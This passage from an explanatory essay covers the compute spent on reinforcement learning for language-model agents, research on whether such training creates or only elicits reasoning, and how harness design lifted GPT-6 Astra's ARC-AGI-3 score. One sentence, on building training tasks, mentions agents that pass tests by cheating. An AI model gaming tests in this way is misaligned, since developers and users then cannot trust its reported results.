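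The share of training compute used after pretraining has grown since. OpenAI said that it used about ten times as much compute to train o3's reasoning as o1's. DeepSeek reported in late 2025 that post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2 had taken more than 10 per cent as much compute as pretraining. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used roughly as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without giving the proportions.

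R1's 5 per cent paid for skill at competition mathematics, while developers are now paying for agents that work for hours, so a bigger bill doesn't mean that planning has become harder to add. Longer tasks cost more to learn from. An attempt at a mathematics problem may take ten thousand tokens and an attempt at a day's programming may take millions, but each may produce only a single verdict of "right" or "wrong".

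The extra spending has not produced sudden leaps either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought a large expansion of reinforcement learning might get agents to eight-hour tasks by August 2025. He estimates that progress that year was perhaps 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, but he found no very large jumps.

Agents also cost money to run. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October 2026, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000. Someone who stole a model would avoid the cost of training it but would still have to pay to run it.

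### What the bill leaves out

DeepSeek's figures cover only the final training runs. The V3 report expressly excludes earlier research and trial experiments from its figure. The $294,000 for R1 excludes DeepSeek's first trial of the method, on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. Neither figure includes salaries or spending on failed ideas.

They also leave out most of the cost of creating tasks for agents to practise on. A mathematics problem needs only an answer key, but a programming task needs a working copy of the software, tests that catch wrong solutions, and some protection against agents that pass the tests by cheating. Somebody has to build thousands of these tasks, and agents aren't yet much help. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29 per cent of the work of building environments for training and evaluation, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI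 уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

It may be impossible to build a good test for some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which METR asked language models to design new evaluations, a job that depends on judgement. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. If the method needs a checkable result, adding a planner takes few resources for programming and mathematics, but nobody knows how much it takes for running a business.

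Turning language models into agents also took research time. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, eighteen months after GPT-4, and some of that time went into working out how to do this training. DeepSeek released R1, with a description of the method, four months after o1-preview, so anyone can now skip most of that research. Agents may be speeding up the rest. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) in October 2026 as it had up to October 2025, mostly because of AI assistance. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication.

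### Creating ability or bringing it out

If reinforcement learning turns a base model from a poor problem-solver into a good one with only 5 per cent more computation, the base model may already have had the ability. This matters to anyone who hopes to make a model safer by leaving out reinforcement learning.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did clearly better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds.

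A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises its chance on the first to 95 per cent and lowers its chance on the second to zero. With $k$ independent attempts, the chance of solving a problem at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$:

| Attempts | Base model, average of the two problems | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
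| 1 | 5% | 47.5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range they tried. Lucky guesses seem unlikely to explain the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time, but the researchers found valid reasoning in a sample of the base models' successful answers. The pattern also appeared in programming, where guessing hardly ever works.

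A base model that needs a hundred attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise the right one. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) does without a checker by drawing answers in proportion to $p(x)^{4}$ instead of $p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability the base model gives to a whole answer $x$. Applying the fourth power to each word in turn would give different results. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which has a 60 per cent chance and leads to six equally likely endings, or with B, which has a 40 per cent chance and leads to only one. Raising the first word's probabilities to the fourth power makes A the choice 84 per cent of the time. If the power is applied to whole answers instead, B is chosen 98 per cent of the time, because its single answer is four times as likely as any of A's. The method therefore takes account of where a first step leads, which is a little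 like planning.

Because nobody can list every possible answer, one sampling method writes an answer, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point onwards, and keeps or rejects each new version according to its probability. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model, it raised the score on a set of competition problems from 49.6 to 74.8 per cent, compared with 78.5 for reinforcement learning. On a programming test, it scored 57.3 per cent, slightly better than reinforcement learning's 53.7. The method avoids the extra training, but it wrote several times as much text as ordinary sampling and so needs more computation at run time.

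Venhoff and colleagues (2025) altered a base model's activations instead. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, they identified directions in the activations that correspond to steps such as checking a result or going back, and shifted the activations along them at suitable moments. This closed up to 91 per cent of the gap between the base model and a reasoning model on mathematics problems, while steering only 12 per cent of the tokens. However, a reasoning model chose the moments. Knowing when to abandon one line and try another is a large part of planning, so the reasoning model supplied some of the skill that the base model lacked.

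This evidence comes mainly from short problems, and from base models that may already have been trained on examples of reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Others reply that the training in these studies was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some puzzles that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. One was a planning task, not in the training data, in which the model directs robot arms on a grid to move coloured boxes to matching targets. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. In mathematics, where the starting model was already strong, the trained model sometimes did no better,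 or even did worse, when both had many attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

*ProRL* starts from a model that had already learned from R1's written reasoning, not from a pure predictor. Still, its results make it hard to maintain that reinforcement learning never adds anything. The two sets of results are compatible if short training mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, while longer training on varied puzzles lets a model build on easy successes until it can do things it almost never did before.

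Teaching a model to recover from mistakes can take very little data. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters a maze-like task in which it sees only the exits from its current position and may discover a dead end several moves too late. Training used 300 examples. Adding failed routes, each labelled with the point to go back to, raised the success rate by 72.7 percentage points over training on correct solutions alone. In Blocksworld, with about 3,000 training problems, the gain was 13 points. AutoGPT badly needed this skill, but in this training an exact checker had to label every failure, and there is no such checker for the web.

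For agents, the distinction between creating an ability and bringing it out matters less than it seems, because an agent has to succeed reliably. If a task has 200 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish about once in 28,000 attempts. A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will finish in 82 per cent of attempts. Yue and colleagues might say that the first model already had the ability, but an agent dealing with real bank accounts can't fail thousands of times before it succeeds.

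### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, then reach the goal in few moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another.

Neither harness contains a planner. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next and, when the record gets too long, replaces it with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is about as large at the same setting:

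| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The better harness also cost less, since Astra didn't have to work out the game from scratch. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to keep, so the better record of the game probably helped too.

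OpenAI had found the same weakness in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. AutoGPT had lost track of what it was doing for much the same reason. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

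A few lines of ordinary software can make a large difference to a model that can already plan, but the choice of model also matters. With the same settings, Sol scored far below Astra, though on a different set of games. Astra also outscored Sol in the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the games that Astra later played. Much of the press compared that 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which mixes the effect of the software with the effect of changing the model.

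The 37-point gap doesn't measure the difficulty of planning alone, because an agent that forgets its reasoning loses the rules it has discovered as well as its plan. Some of the gap therefore comes from losing part of the world model. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised, so the adapter restores the conditions Astra learned in and might have done little for GPT-4. The games are also deterministic and have definite goals, which ARC Prize contrasts with the open-ended real world.

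ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For each game, Astra built its own tools, including models of the game, search algorithms and planners. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and later a model of the moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened. Agents in earlier experiments had gained little from being given a perfect simulator, whereas Astra wrote both the simulator and the planner and needed the harness only to run them.
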